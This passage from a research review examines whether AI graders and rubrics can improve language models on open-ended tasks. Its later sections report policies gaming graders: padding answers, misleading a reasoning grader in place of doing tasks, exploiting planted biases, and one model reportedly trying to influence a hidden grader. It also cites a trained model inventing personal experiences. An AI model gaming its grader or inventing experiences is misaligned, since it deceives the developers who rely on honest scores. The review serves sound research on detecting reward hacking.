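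Quality doesn't always fall, either. When Reddy M and Karmakar selected programs with a learned checker, quality collapsed in a tiny programming language but only levelled off in a richer one. Today's graders can also reason about an answer and consult a rubric, which the reward models in these experiments could not do, so the exact curves may not apply to them.

### Is judging easier than doing?

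*Rubric Curriculum RL* (Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) tests the claim that judging is easier than generating. A model writes several answers, compares them in pairs and picks the one that wins most often. The generation–verification gap is the average quality of the picked answers minus the average quality of a single answer. On short fiction, with GPT-5.2 as the measure of quality, models with 4 and 8 billion parameters both showed a gap, and the larger model's was bigger. This fits the premise that stronger models are better graders, although GPT-5.2 may favour the same kinds of writing as the models it scored. Under the selection formula, any ρ above zero produces a gap, so finding one shows that training can start but not how far it can go.

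On some tasks, models aren't reliably better at checking answers than at producing them. *The Future of Facts* (2026) found a robust gap between the two on factual questions only during a particular phase of a model's exposure to the facts, and cites earlier work that found no gap on a standard question set. This makes sense if checking a fact requires knowing it.

Splitting a task into steps and checking each one can greatly raise a model's success rate. *Verify to Amplify* (2026) proves that a learned checker of individual reasoning steps can turn a weak generator into a highly accurate one. Suppose an argument has ten steps and a model gets each right half the time. It will get the whole argument right about once in a thousand attempts. If a perfect checker rejects every wrong step and the model has ten tries at each, the success rate rises to about 99%. But this requires steps that can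 be judged separately, and some tasks don't divide that way, such as writing a novel, which can be bad as a whole even if each scene is good.

Sceptics on LessWrong, an online forum where AI safety researchers have debated the question, argue from computer science that checking a solution can be harder than producing one. For example, it is easy to write a program that eventually stops, but no algorithm can tell for every program whether it will stop. Most computer scientists believe that P ≠ NP, which implies that some problems are hard to solve even though their solutions are easy to check. This claim doesn't cover problems whose solutions are hard to check, and Wei's verifier's law is similarly restricted.

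The usual reply is that a checker can reject anything unclear and ask for a simpler program. Confirming a flaw is also much easier than finding it, so one model can look for flaws while a person or another model checks the ones it reports. In *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, the AI safety researcher Jan Leike applies this to large codebases, where judging bugs a model has pointed out is easier for a person than finding them alone. Sceptics answer that confirming the reported bugs doesn't show there are no others.

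This is a bigger problem against an adversary. A commenter on *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* observes that writers can stick to what they understand, while checkers have to deal with whatever they receive. An adversary can look for a flaw that the checker will miss. A policy can create the same difficulty without intending to deceive. When Reddy M and Karmakar prompted a model to inflate a judge's scores for its code, the model failed, but selecting from honest attempts produced gaps of 0.53 between the judge's score and the test result. Training repeats this kind of selection many times.

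Rejecting unclear answers makes the grader harder to exploit, but it also teaches the policy to avoid good ideas that are hard to check. That loss may be small for a legal memo but large for a research proposal.

John Wentworth, who wrote the post, argues more broadly that most household goods are worse than they could cheaply be, because buyers don't notice the faults and manufacturers therefore have little reason to fix them. Others reply that people still gain enormously from buying a fridge instead of building one. Both can be right, since an imperfect grader can bring large improvements while leaving the faults it can't detect.

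Wentworth's other examples show two limits on grading. He says he couldn't write a test for which fridge is best by his own long-term values, so a rubric for this would have gaps even if the grader applied it perfectly. He also couldn't tell from a biology paper whether its result was correct, because the paper doesn't contain enough information.

The blog post *Rethinking Verifiability* helps explain what extra resources can do for a grader. A critique of an answer, or a record of running its code, saves effort but in principle adds no information, since a grader with unlimited computing power could work it out. A reference answer, however, can supply something the grader would not know how to obtain. Critics and longer reasoning should therefore help most when the evidence is in the answer but hard to extract. If quality depends on an experiment that nobody has run, a stronger grader can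 still only guess, though its guess may be better.

### When the policy improves as fast as the grader

A better grader helps only if it is better at judging the new policy's answers. Gao and colleagues found that a larger policy did not overoptimize more against the same reward model, and that a larger reward model was harder to exploit. If that holds generally, improving both at the same pace would reduce overoptimization. But they compared only two policy sizes, and they thought their models were too weak to manipulate the reward model deliberately.

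Shared errors are a reason to expect graders to fall behind. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that models made more similar mistakes as they became more capable. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) shows that when a judge and another model agree on a wrong answer, the judge marks it correct.

Suppose 30% of a policy's answers are wrong and the grader misses half of them, so 15% of all answers are undetected errors. In the next generation, only 10% are wrong, but the grader misses nine-tenths of those, leaving 9% undetected. The new policy is better, but the grader now catches errors in only 1% of answers, down from 15%, so further training has far fewer detected errors to learn from. Progress could therefore slow even though both the policy and the grader had improved.

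But a grader doesn't always have to improve as fast as the model it trains. Motwani and colleagues used a frozen copy of the original policy as the grader and added new criteria during training, and the policy kept improving for more than 1,000 steps. Measuring such progress is harder to automate. Kohli cites a proof by Dorner and colleagues that when a judge is no more capable than the model it evaluates, correcting for the judge's biases can at best halve the ground-truth data needed.

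### Why an imperfect grader need not cause a stall

*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) analyses a checker that accepts every correct answer and some wrong ones. Suppose that before training it accepts 50% of a policy's answers and 10% of those are wrong, so 45% of all answers are correct. After training it accepts 80%. If 30% of the accepted answers are now wrong, 56% of all answers are correct, so training has helped even though the error rate among accepted answers has tripled. If half of them are wrong, only 40% of all answers are correct, so training has done harm.

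The share of wrong answers among accepted answers doesn't necessarily grow during training. Rewarding accepted errors makes them more common, and this effect strengthens as they become more common. But learning to give correct answers can counteract this, for example if a policy that learns to solve a problem stops using a shortcut. Moya and colleagues derive the exact condition under which the share of errors grows, which can hold at one point in training and fail at another.

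No one can tell from the training record which case applies, because it would look the same whether the accepted answers were right or wrong. The paper proves that no correction based on that record alone can guarantee fewer accepted errors without also risking the loss of correct answers. Audits that establish whether some of the accepted answers are right can provide the missing information. For legal memos, an audit might take a few hours of a lawyer's time. For research proposals, it could mean carrying out the research, so graders are most likely to fall behind unnoticed on the tasks where checking them takes the most work.

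## Training experiments in which rubric rewards improved open-ended answers

Researchers have trained several open models against rubrics or other AI graders and measured better results afterwards. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* calls rubric rewards an "established" way to improve scientific reasoning and factuality. Some of the gains in science and mathematics have been confirmed on questions with known answers. For medical advice and creative writing, almost all the evidence in the experiments below comes from scores given by other language models.

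### Rubrics compared with a single score

*Rubrics as Rewards*, which Scale AI's researchers presented at the 2026 International Conference on Learning Representations, tested whether grading with a rubric gives a better reward than a score out of ten given without one. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B, an open 7-billion-parameter model from Alibaba, and used OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini to grade its answers. They tested the models trained on medicine on HealthBench and those trained on science on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level multiple-choice questions. The best rubric-trained models beat those trained on the score alone by up to 31% in medicine and 7% in science. These are relative gains. Models of this size answer about a third of GPQA-Diamond correctly, so the 7% gain is only two or three percentage points.

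The grader that gave only a mark had no reference answer, but the model that wrote the rubrics worked from one. A smaller experiment, which trained on about 3,500 HealthBench prompts and tested on 1,000 others, helps separate the effect of the rubrics from that of the reference answers.

| What the policy learned from | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Imitating expert answers, without reinforcement learning | 20.4% |
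| A mark out of ten | 23.9% |
| A mark out of ten from a grader that sees a reference answer | 31.7% |
| A synthetic rubric written without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| A physician-written rubric | 34.8% |
| A synthetic rubric written from a reference answer | 35.9% |

Giving the grader either a reference answer or a rubric improved results by about 8 points over grading with neither, and giving it a rubric written from a reference answer improved them by 12. A developer who already has good reference answers therefore gains about 4 points by turning them into rubrics. In the main experiment, criteria written for each question did better than a fixed list of general criteria, such as being concise and correct.

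GPT-4o-mini provided both the training rewards and the final HealthBench scores. Physicians wrote HealthBench's criteria, so the test can reveal gaps in the synthetic training rubrics. It less easily reveals GPT-4o-mini's grading errors, because the same errors can raise a policy's score in both training and testing.

### Writing and emotional intelligence

Criteria for a good story are harder to write than criteria for a safe dose of medicine. In *Reinforcement Learning with Rubric Anchors*, Huang, Zhuang and colleagues (2025) attempted the harder task with more than 10,000 rubrics written by people, models or both together. They used the rubrics to train Qwen3-30B-A3B, a 30-billion-parameter model, on only about 5,000 examples. The resulting model, Rubicon-preview, averaged 70.5 on seven benchmarks, up from 65.3. DeepSeek-V3, which is more than twenty times as large, averaged 68.1.

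The average gain of 5.2 points combines results from different kinds of tests. Language models score the two writing tests and the test of emotional intelligence, and Rubicon-preview gained between 4 and 6 points on each. Programs check the three tests of following precise instructions, and it gained 4.5 and 6.1 points on two of these and lost 1.9 on the third. Its largest gain, 13 points, was on Judgemark, which measures how well a model judges other models' writing. Without Judgemark, the average gain falls to 3.9 points.

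*Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) found a similar pattern in an outside comparison. Rubicon-preview did better than the original model on several open-ended benchmarks, especially Arena-Hard, and worse on two instruction-following tests. Huang and colleagues also had people score answers at scale, and they report that standard benchmarks did not consistently reflect this feedback. They give no figures, so readers can't tell whether people liked the trained model more or less than the benchmarks suggest.

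One of their examples gives some reason for doubt. A rubric for "plain narrative" asks for short, simple sentences and understated emotion. When asked when it had felt most alive, the trained model invented a solo trek through the Swiss Alps and wrote "My body was a symphony of ache". The original model had said that it was an AI without such experiences and invited the user to share a story. The new answer is more vivid, but it isn't plain, and some users would object to the invented past. The rubric has no criterion about honesty, so even a grader that applied it perfectly could have rewarded the invention.

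Training on one kind of rubric could also damage other skills. When the researchers trained only on creativity and empathy, scores on two instruction-following tests fell by about 6 points. Training in stages, with instruction-following first, reduced this problem. The final policy still lost 4.3 points on a coding benchmark and 2.7 on GPQA-Diamond, although it gained 4.2 on a mathematics competition. Even if a task can be trained on its own, adding it to a general-purpose model may therefore make the model worse at other tasks.

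In a small experiment in *Autorubric* (2026), training on expert-written criteria for complex instructions raised the average score on 81 validation prompts from 0.756 to 0.795, while the answers became a third shorter. The gain therefore didn't come from longer answers, which usually meet more criteria because they cover more ground. A version of Google's Gemini 3 Flash supplied both the training rewards and the final scores. The researchers also used those 81 prompts to choose the best version of the model, which probably inflates the gain.

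### Rubrics for questions with known answers

In *Reward and Guidance through Rubrics*, Bi, Liu and colleagues (2025) used fixed answers to measure what rubrics add. They trained on about 10,000 questions from subjects including physics, chemistry, social science and finance. OpenAI's o3 model wrote a solution to each question, and the researchers discarded solutions with wrong final answers. o3 then used the remaining solutions to write criteria for intermediate results, final answers and reasoning steps. Qwen3-32B was the grader. The table gives average scores across twelve benchmarks for policies trained from the base version of Qwen2.5-7B.

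| Training | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 44.6% |
| Automatic check of the final answer | 52.3% |
| Single overall score from the grader | 52.7% |
| Rubric reward | 53.7% |
| Rubric reward plus rewritten answers | 55.8% |

Rubrics can help even when an automatic check exists, because they give partial credit. If every attempt at a physics problem ends in the wrong answer, a rubric can still give a higher score to the one that set up the right equation. The method in the last row adds a step for when no attempt meets every criterion. The policy receives its best attempt and the criteria that attempt failed, then writes an improved answer to learn from. This step added 2.1 points, more than the 1.4 gained by replacing the answer check with a rubric reward.

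Nearly all the benefit of the rubric reward came from criteria about factual results. Adding criteria about the reasoning raised the average by only 0.2 points. This is a reason for caution about expecting the same benefit for research plans and other work with few intermediate results to check. The differences between methods are also small, and Bi and colleagues report the best of ten saved versions of each policy. With a 3-billion-parameter policy, the rubric reward alone did slightly worse than Alibaba's standard instruction-trained model (43.6% against 43.9%), although the full method reached 45.5%.

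In *Rubric-Grounded Reinforcement Learning*, Bhattarai, Boureima and colleagues (2026) gave the grader information that the policy didn't have. GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, turned a collection of US government scientific documents into about 100,000 questions, each with a source passage and five to ten grading criteria. The policy, Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, answered without the passage, and the smaller GPT-OSS-20B graded the answer with access to it. The passage helps the grader catch unsupported claims, and the policy can't earn points by copying it.

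On questions held back from training, the policy's rubric score rose from 26.1% to 71.7%. A version trained only to imitate answers from the same documents scored 41.8%. But the grader used in training gave all these scores, and the researchers acknowledge that they have no human check or second grader to rule out reward hacking. Accuracy rose less on four benchmarks with fixed answers, by 0.9 and 2.8 points on two mathematics tests and by 8.7 and 8.1 points on two overlapping versions of GPQA.

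The GPQA gains are hard to interpret because the policy started at about 25%, the score expected from guessing on four-option questions. It may have learned to reason better about science, or it may have learned to use knowledge it already had in a multiple-choice test. The much larger rise in the rubric score may be real, since explaining a technical document and passing an exam are different skills, but GPQA's fixed answers can't confirm most of it.

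### Whether the grader has to be stronger than the policy

A grader that sees a passage hidden from the policy has an advantage even if it is no more capable than the policy. Aggarwal, Ghazvininejad and colleagues (2026) studied grading without that advantage in *Reasoning over mathematical objects*. Their method, RLLM, uses a reasoning model as the reward model, which thinks through an answer before scoring it and doesn't need a written rubric. They trained Qwen3-1.7B on 3,000 mathematics problems whose answers a simple program can't reliably check, and the graders in the table below saw no reference answers. They then tested the trained models on five mathematics competitions with known numerical answers.

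| Grader used in training | Average competition score |
|---|---|
| No further training | 35.2% |
| Best conventional reward model | 36.1% |
| Qwen3-1.7B, the same model as the policy | 38.8% |
| Qwen3-1.7B, trained to grade its own answers | 37.8% |
| Qwen3-32B | 41.9% |
| Qwen3-32B, trained to grade other models' answers | 40.4–41.1% |
| Qwen3-32B, trained to grade the policy's answers | 43.4% |

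To train the best grader, the researchers collected answers from the policy and had GPT-OSS-120B label each one right or wrong. They rewarded the grader whenever its verdict matched the label. Training on other models' answers made graders more accurate on those models' answers but did not help the policy, plausibly because the graders had learned to spot mistakes that this policy didn't make.

Aggarwal and colleagues conclude that the grader must be substantially stronger than the policy and must train on the policy's own answers, but their results support only the weaker claim that both help. The policy still gained 3.6 points when the untrained 1.7-billion-parameter model graded it, compared with 8.2 points with the best grader. Training the larger grader on the policy's answers added only 1.5 points, a difference that another run might not reproduce.

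A poor grader can make a model worse. In another experiment in the paper, a 4-billion-parameter model trained on problems whose answers were complex expressions, and a checker compared each answer with a reference. With a specialised 1.5-billion-parameter checker, which had matched human judgments on 83% of a set of difficult comparisons, the model's average score fell from 13.3% to 9.5%. With GPT-OSS-120B as the checker, which had matched human judgments on 95%, the average rose to 31.8%.

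These results matter most for the strongest models, because no stronger model exists to grade them or to label answers for training their graders. A developer can still use its best model to train weaker ones, but that only helps them catch up.

Extra information could partly make up for a weak grader. When the untrained 1.7-billion-parameter grader also saw reference answers, the policy reached 40.7%, 5.5 points above its starting score. Reference answers did not help the best 32-billion-parameter grader (43.2% against 43.4%). *Rubrics as Rewards* reports a similar effect. Policies trained with a 7-billion-parameter grader scored 3.3 points lower than those trained with GPT-4o-mini when the graders had no rubrics, but only 1.2 points lower when they had them. However, a stronger model had written those rubrics from reference answers, so the developer still needed a source of expertise.

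The evidence that stronger graders help comes from mathematics. On open-ended requests, Aggarwal and colleagues tested only one grader, a copy of the original policy that compared answers in pairs. Training raised the policy's score on AlpacaEval, a test of general requests, from 37.5% to 43.9% with GPT-4o as the judge. On a creative writing test judged by GPT-4.1, the score rose from 6.9% to 14.7%, although training with one conventional reward model raised it to 15.8%. So a policy's open-ended answers can improve, as judged by another model, without a stronger grader, though experts might not agree that they improved.

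### What small models can show about frontier training

The main experiments differ in how much of their evidence survives without trusting a grader's view of quality.

| Study | Gains on fixed answers or automatic checks | Gains according to another model |
|---|---|---|
| *Rubrics as Rewards* | 7% relative gain on GPQA-Diamond | Up to 31% relative gain on HealthBench |
| Huang and colleagues | Mixed: some instruction and mathematics tests up, coding and science down | 4 to 6 points on writing and emotional intelligence |
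| Bi and colleagues | 1.4 points over an answer check, or 3.5 with rewriting | None needed |
| Bhattarai and colleagues | 1 to 9 points on four benchmarks | 46 points on held-out rubrics |
| Aggarwal and colleagues | 8.2 points in mathematics competitions | 6.4 points on AlpacaEval |

None of these papers gives figures for how people rated the trained policies' answers. The first column shows that AI grading can teach real skills, but mainly on tasks where somebody could have written an answer key. The second column covers the tasks most relevant to the dispute between the widening and stall views, but scores on them can rise because a policy has learned to exploit its grader.

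The policies had between 1.7 and 30 billion parameters, and far stronger models existed when the researchers trained them, which probably made improvement easier. A weak policy often omits things that a stronger model would include, so a rubric can transfer some of the stronger model's knowledge. For example, after training, Llama-3.1-8B came close to the rubric score of GPT-OSS-120B, which had written the rubrics. Catching up in this way is useful for improving cheap models, but it is little evidence of whether rubrics can improve the best model.

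Some evidence suggests that useful rubrics don't have to come from a much stronger model. *Rubrics as Rewards* compared rubrics that different models wrote without reference answers. Training with rubrics from a 7-billion-parameter model led to a HealthBench score of 31.9%, compared with 34.2% for rubrics from GPT-4o and 23.9% for grades given without a rubric. GPT-4o-mini still did the grading, so the trained model's improvement didn't depend only on a model its own size.

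Frontier developers also have advantages these experiments lacked, including graders that may be much better at learning to grade. When Aggarwal and colleagues trained their graders, the 32-billion-parameter model's verdicts became 10 percentage points more accurate, while the 1.7-billion-parameter model's barely improved. Even if that pattern continues in frontier models, they would still need reliable labels to learn from, which are scarce for tasks that are hard to judge.

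## Training experiments in which models learned to exploit the grader

When language models grade the answers, higher scores could partly reflect the trained model learning to exploit its grader. Several research groups have tested for this by having a second, usually stronger grader score the same answers during training and checking whether its scores rise too.

### How false credit grows during training

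Mahmoud and colleagues at Scale AI ran the most detailed test of this kind for rubrics. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on about 12,500 medical and 19,800 scientific prompts, using synthetic rubrics from Li and colleagues' collection. For each subject, they trained one policy with a weak grader, GPT-4o-mini, and one with a strong grader, GPT-OSS-120B, and kept the other training settings the same. Their reference grader was a panel of three frontier models from different companies: GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6.

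Every 25 training steps, they had the policy answer 300 test prompts and looked for criteria that the training grader credited now but had not credited at the previous check. They define the exploitation rate as the share of this new credit that the whole panel rejects:

exploitation rate = (weight of newly credited criteria that all three panel members reject) / (weight of all newly credited criteria)

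Suppose the policy's latest answers earn credit for criteria worth 40 points that its previous answers missed, and all three panel members reject criteria worth 16 of those points. The exploitation rate is then 40%. A criterion doesn't count as exploited if even one panel member accepts it, so the measure tends to understate exploitation.

With the weak grader, the panel's rejection rate for what the grader had just started rewarding rose during training from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With the strong grader, the rate stayed between 15% and 21% in medicine and between 19% and 28% in science, with no upward trend.

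Part of that rise could come from chance rather than from the policy learning to exploit the grader. As real improvement slows, chance differences between successive sets of answers make up more of the new credit, and the grader may be wrong about those more often. But progress also levelled off late in the medical run with the strong grader, and the exploitation rate didn't climb there. The problem also occurred in policies larger than 7 billion parameters. When the researchers repeated the weak-grader medical run with 14 and 32 billion parameters, the larger policies earned higher scores from the panel, but the exploitation rate again started near 39% and rose by about 25 percentage points.

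The policies still improved, at least by the panel's standards. In the medical run with the weak grader, the panel's reward rose from 0.25 to 0.38 by step 250, then slipped to 0.36 by step 450. The same policy's HealthBench score, graded by GPT-4.1, rose from 0.214 to 0.293 at step 200, then fell to 0.277. That fall is about a fifth of the gain, although the paper's text gives the figure as a quarter. The policy trained with the strong grader reached 0.319 at step 350 and ended at 0.316. A developer with only the weak grader would have done better to stop at around step 200, but could not have known this from the training reward, which kept rising.

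### What the graders got wrong

The four runs produced 53,447 false credits. Mahmoud and colleagues had GPT-5.4 describe why the grader made each mistake, then had a smaller model sort the descriptions. In 36% of cases the criterion had several parts and the answer met only some of them. In 35% the grader credited something that the answer implied but never stated, or a claim that lacked the required explanation. In the other 29% the answer was on the right topic but didn't make the specific point, as when the tenant's adviser says "promptly" instead of giving the legal deadline.

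The weak grader made about seven times as many of these mistakes as the strong one, but the mix of mistake types was almost the same for both and hardly changed during training. Mahmoud and colleagues take this as a sign that the mistakes come from the general difficulty of checking criteria, not from one model's particular weaknesses. It also suggests that the policies learned to write answers that nearly meet many criteria, which the grader then counted as met, rather than discovering a clever trick.

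### A warning sign inside the policy

Running three frontier models at every check is expensive, so the researchers also looked for a signal that needs no second grader. They show the policy the rubric, have it write ten answers to each prompt, and then calculate how probable the policy finds those answers with and without the rubric in view. They call the difference the self-internalization gap:

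gap = average of (log-probability per token without the rubric − log-probability per token with it)

A token is a word or part of a word. The gap is normally negative because the policy was given the rubric when it wrote the answers. It moves towards zero as the policy learns to write, without the rubric, what it would have written with it.

In all four runs, the gap and the panel's reward had correlations between 0.91 and 0.97 and peaked within 100 steps of each other. With the weak grader, the gap stopped closing partway through training, while the training reward peaked at or near the end. Developers could use the point where the gap stops closing as a signal to end training, and checking for it takes little compute.

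The policies trained with the weak grader still scored far below what they could achieve with the rubric in view. In medicine, the original model scored 0.75 with the panel when it could see the criteria, twice the highest score the trained policy reached without them. That comparison favors the original model, because many criteria reveal the fact that the answer should contain. The gap is also measured against the rubric, so a developer can't use it to detect that the rubric rewards the wrong things.

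### When correct grading rewards worse answers

Mahmoud and colleagues also compared the final answers of the medical policy trained with the strong grader to the original model's answers on 500 prompts. The panel's three models preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts when they judged with the rubric, but preferred the original model on 78.4% when they judged without one. The table shows their average ratings without a rubric, on a scale from 1 to 7.

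| Quality | Original model | Trained policy |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

Stronger graders using the same rubric preferred the trained policy to the original model, which is evidence against grader error as the cause. The ratings without a rubric also confirm that the trained policy's answers had become more complete, which is mostly what the rubrics measured. The answers got worse in ways that the criteria hardly covered, so the problem is a gap in the rubric, and a perfect grader using it would have rewarded the same answers.

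The rubrics gave 90% of their weight to things an answer should contain and only 9% to things it should avoid. This imbalance arises easily because a rubric writer can list the facts a good answer needs but not every way an answer might mislead or ramble. During training, the share of criteria that answers satisfied rose from 28% to 43% for things to include and slipped from 52% to 50% for things to avoid. The biggest jump, from 26% to 60%, was for safety disclaimers such as advice to consult a doctor.

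The answers also nearly tripled in length. The researchers compared answers to the same prompt at different points in training. Answers with more of the listed content contained more false claims, but the proportion of claims that were false was no higher. The policy seems to have padded its answers while its error rate stayed roughly constant. This explanation rests on correlations, and the researchers didn't test it by retraining with a more balanced rubric. *RubricArmor* (2026) points out that existing remedies act during training and leave such defects in the rubric.

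A stronger training grader reduced the damage but didn't eliminate it. In medicine, the overall rating fell by 2.26 points with the weak grader and 0.95 with the strong one. In science, it fell by 1.65 and 0.31 points, respectively. Even the best of the four policies won only 37.6% of its comparisons with the original model. On HealthBench's prompts, where the answers grew less, the medical policy's overall rating fell by 0.24 points.

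The judges' preference for the original model depends partly on their instructions. The researchers told them to rate a long answer with several errors below a short accurate one, and listed conciseness among the qualities to consider. The scale for factual correctness counts errors, so a longer answer loses points even if it has no more errors per sentence. That may be the right standard for medical advice, where each false statement can do harm, but some patients might prefer the fuller answer, and no doctors compared the pairs of answers.

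### Graders that reason before scoring

In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues at Meta and Yale (2026) tested reasoning graders with a design borrowed from Gao, Schulman and Hilton. They treated GPT-OSS-120B as the gold standard and trained smaller Qwen3 models to copy its 0-to-9 scores on general requests. Some of these graders gave a score immediately, while others were also trained on the gold-standard model's written reasoning and reasoned before scoring. They then trained three policies of 4 to 8 billion parameters against the small graders.

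Every policy trained against a non-reasoning grader ended up exploiting it. Most reached the highest possible reward, while the gold-standard score rose and then fell. Larger graders, up to 14 billion parameters, raised the peak and delayed the fall but didn't prevent it. The fall also occurred with a penalty on drift from the original policy, and with rubrics that the gold-standard model had written for each request.

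With reasoning graders of 4 and 8 billion parameters, the gold-standard score kept rising, slowly at first and then quickly after 700 to 1,000 steps. But the Llama policy, which had 8 billion parameters, had stopped doing the tasks. In the 100 or so examples the researchers inspected, it instead produced text that misled the grader about what a good response would be. This also worked on GPT-4.1, which had played no part in training. When GPT-4.1 judged responses to Arena-Hard's creative writing prompts, the policy beat Gemini 2.0 Flash about 90% of the time and ranked above several much stronger models. Rewriting the gold-standard model's instructions to warn it about the pattern didn't help. The other two policies did not do as well on the benchmark.

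The graders' agreement with the gold standard on a fixed set of answers poorly predicted what happened in training.

| Grader | Agreement on fixed answers | Gold-standard score late in training |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, no reasoning | 87.8 | Fell |
| 14B, no reasoning, with rubrics | 89.7 | Fell |
| 8B, reasoning, without learning from the gold-standard model's reasoning | 86.0 | Fell |
| 4B, reasoning, with that learning | 85.9 | Kept rising |
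| 8B, reasoning, with that learning | 89.3 | Kept rising |

The 4-billion-parameter grader agreed with the gold standard less often than the 14-billion one, yet policies trained against it scored far better with the gold standard. The most likely explanation is that graders trained on the gold-standard model's reasoning learned its errors along with its judgment, so outputs that fooled them also fooled the gold-standard model. Graders trained to write about 40 tokens of reasoning also led to worse exploitation than those trained to write about 200, and graders that wrote nearly 1,000 did better than both.

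Reasoning graders can be useful. In Aggarwal and colleagues' mathematics experiments, they raised scores on competitions with known answers, but nobody could have mistaken a refusal for a correct number there. Liu and colleagues discovered the problem in their experiment only by reading the answers. A developer who trusted the two automatic scores would have concluded that the policy was excellent.

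### Planting a bias to see when policies find it

In ordinary training, nobody knows in advance which biases a grader has or when a policy begins to exploit them. In a June 2026 study, Wang and colleagues planted the biases themselves. One grader scored each answer normally, and a second added a bonus of 0.5 if the answer had a chosen feature. The bonus was large, since the researchers counted an answer as successful if the first grader scored it above 0.5. They trained Qwen3-4B on HealthBench and on VerInstruct, a set of instruction-following tasks, with four planted biases in each.

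Six of the eight policies learned to exploit the bias. The researchers judged that exploitation had started once the bonus had clearly separated the two scores and the feature had become common among the highest-scoring answers. They also calculated an odds ratio from the first 60 steps, before any exploitation. A ratio above 1 means answers with the feature were more likely to succeed than answers without it.

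| Planted bias | Tasks | Odds ratio | Exploitation starts at step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blessing phrases | HealthBench | 1.02 | 68 |
| Particular words | HealthBench | 0.91 | 91 |
| Particular words | VerInstruct | 1.09 | 116 |
| A set layout | VerInstruct | 0.86 | 301 |
| Self-praise | HealthBench | 0.57 | 460 |
| Self-praise | VerInstruct | 0.53 | 478 |

Policies were quickest to exploit features that didn't conflict with good answers. Wang and colleagues suggest that ordinary training makes such features more common, which gives the policy more chances to receive the bonus. In the two settings without exploitation, the policy may have produced the feature too rarely for training to reinforce it. Six runs are too few to establish a general rule, but if features that accompany good answers are exploited fastest, that is a problem for rubric writers, because those features are also the natural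 ones to use as criteria.

The harm from exploitation varied a lot. On HealthBench, the original model scored 42.8 and a policy trained without a planted bias scored 47.4. The policies that learned to exploit particular words or blessing phrases scored 44.4 and 43.2 respectively, so training still helped a little. The policy that learned to praise itself scored only 36.1. On a test of instruction following, all three policies trained with planted biases scored below the original model. Scores on Arena-Hard, which relies on a language model's judgment, showed little of this harm. The self-praising policy from VerInstruct scored slightly above the original model, 10.5 against 10.3.

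The same researchers built an AI agent that reads a training log and estimates when exploitation started. It sees the prompts, answers, rubrics and overall scores but not the separate bonus, and it compares early answers with late ones and runs its own calculations. Across the six runs, its estimates were off by an average of 20 steps, compared with 33 for the best general-purpose coding agent. A simpler monitor that examined sampled steps one at a time missed three of the six cases. These results are promising because reading logs is much cheaper than asking experts. But all six runs contained exploitation, so the comparison gives no false-alarm rate, and each run had a single large bias, while a real grader is likely to have many small ones.

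### Working out what a hidden grader wants

In all these experiments, the policies found the graders' weaknesses by blind trial and error. A capable model can also investigate a grader deliberately. Girit, Shor and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Rubric Optimization*, a study by the research company Fulcrum, asked AI agents to discover the preferences of a grader whose rubric they couldn't see. Each rubric rewarded the style of a particular kind of poetry. An agent wrote instructions for a smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, which wrote the poems, and Claude Opus 4.6 scored them. The agent could buy a limited number of scores before submitting its final instructions, which the researchers tested on new topics. They measured success as

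normalized score = (agent's score − score with no guidance) / (score with the rubric in view − score with no guidance)

A score of 0 means the agent learned nothing useful, and 1 means it did as well as instructions written with access to the rubric. In one run, Claude Fable 5 faced the hardest of the five graders, whose rubric described Milton's style. It tried several broad styles, looked for features that high-scoring poems shared, and tested them by changing the instructions. After 36 batches it had closed 91% of the gap between 0 and 1, using fewer than half of the 1,000 scores it was allowed. Agents generally did better with larger budgets, but Fable 5 didn't improve at the largest one and levelled off near Opus 4.6's score.

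The task here was to learn the grader's preferences, so succeeding at it wasn't cheating. If a rubric captured what makes poetry good, an agent that worked out the rubric would have learned to commission better poems. But the same skill would help an agent find a grader's mistakes. According to a researcher's post on backlist, a site that collects links, Fable was also the only model seen trying to influence the hidden grader directly.

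### How far to trust the reference graders

Most of this evidence consists of differences between two language models' scores. *Rubric Dropout* (2026), a paper on reducing such exploitation, partly defends the method by arguing that a fixed bias in the reference grader, such as always scoring half a point too high, shifts its whole curve by the same amount and can't make it fall while the training grader's rises. A fall in the reference score is therefore better evidence than the score's exact level. The argument fails if the bias depends on something that training changes. For example, if the reference grader marks down long answers and training makes the policy's answers longer, the reference scores will fall even if experts would see no decline in quality.

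Rising reference scores are harder to interpret, as Liu and colleagues' policy showed. Mahmoud and colleagues acknowledge that their panel's members may share errors with the training graders. They compared both groups with medical and scientific experts on about 3,200 verdicts per subject. They measured agreement by macro-F1, which has a maximum of 100 and gives equal weight to the criteria that the experts passed and those they failed. The panel members scored between 79 and 81, GPT-OSS-120B scored 80, and GPT-4o-mini scored 76 in medicine and 75 in science.

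The strong training grader therefore matched the experts about as well as the panel did. The panel rejects a fifth of the strong grader's new credits, but experts might well accept some of those, so the exploitation rates for that grader could be too high. The findings about the weak grader are more reliable, because it agreed with the experts less often and the policy trained with it also scored lower on HealthBench.

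*Scrutinizing the Scrutinizer* (Nagori, 2026) trained models to answer questions from supplied documents and rewarded them for sharing words with those documents, a simple proxy for the faithfulness that AI graders look for. Medical research questions with known answers provided a more independent check. The trained models answered 21% of these correctly, compared with 51% for the original model. Many had learned to copy the documents instead of answering, and a grader checking only faithfulness would have rated the copies highly. Because the reward was a word-matching formula rather than a model, the experiment is better evidence of what graders can overlook than of what happens when models are trained against them. Some gaming was harmless, since models that repeated the question in a marked passage remained just as accurate.

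In *Reverse Engineering Human Preferences with Reinforcement Learning*, Alazraki, Tan and colleagues trained a model to write instructions that would raise another model's scores from AI graders. The scores rose, but human experts rated the answers written with and without those instructions almost identically. The higher scores seemed to come from better structure and presentation.

### What each view can take from this

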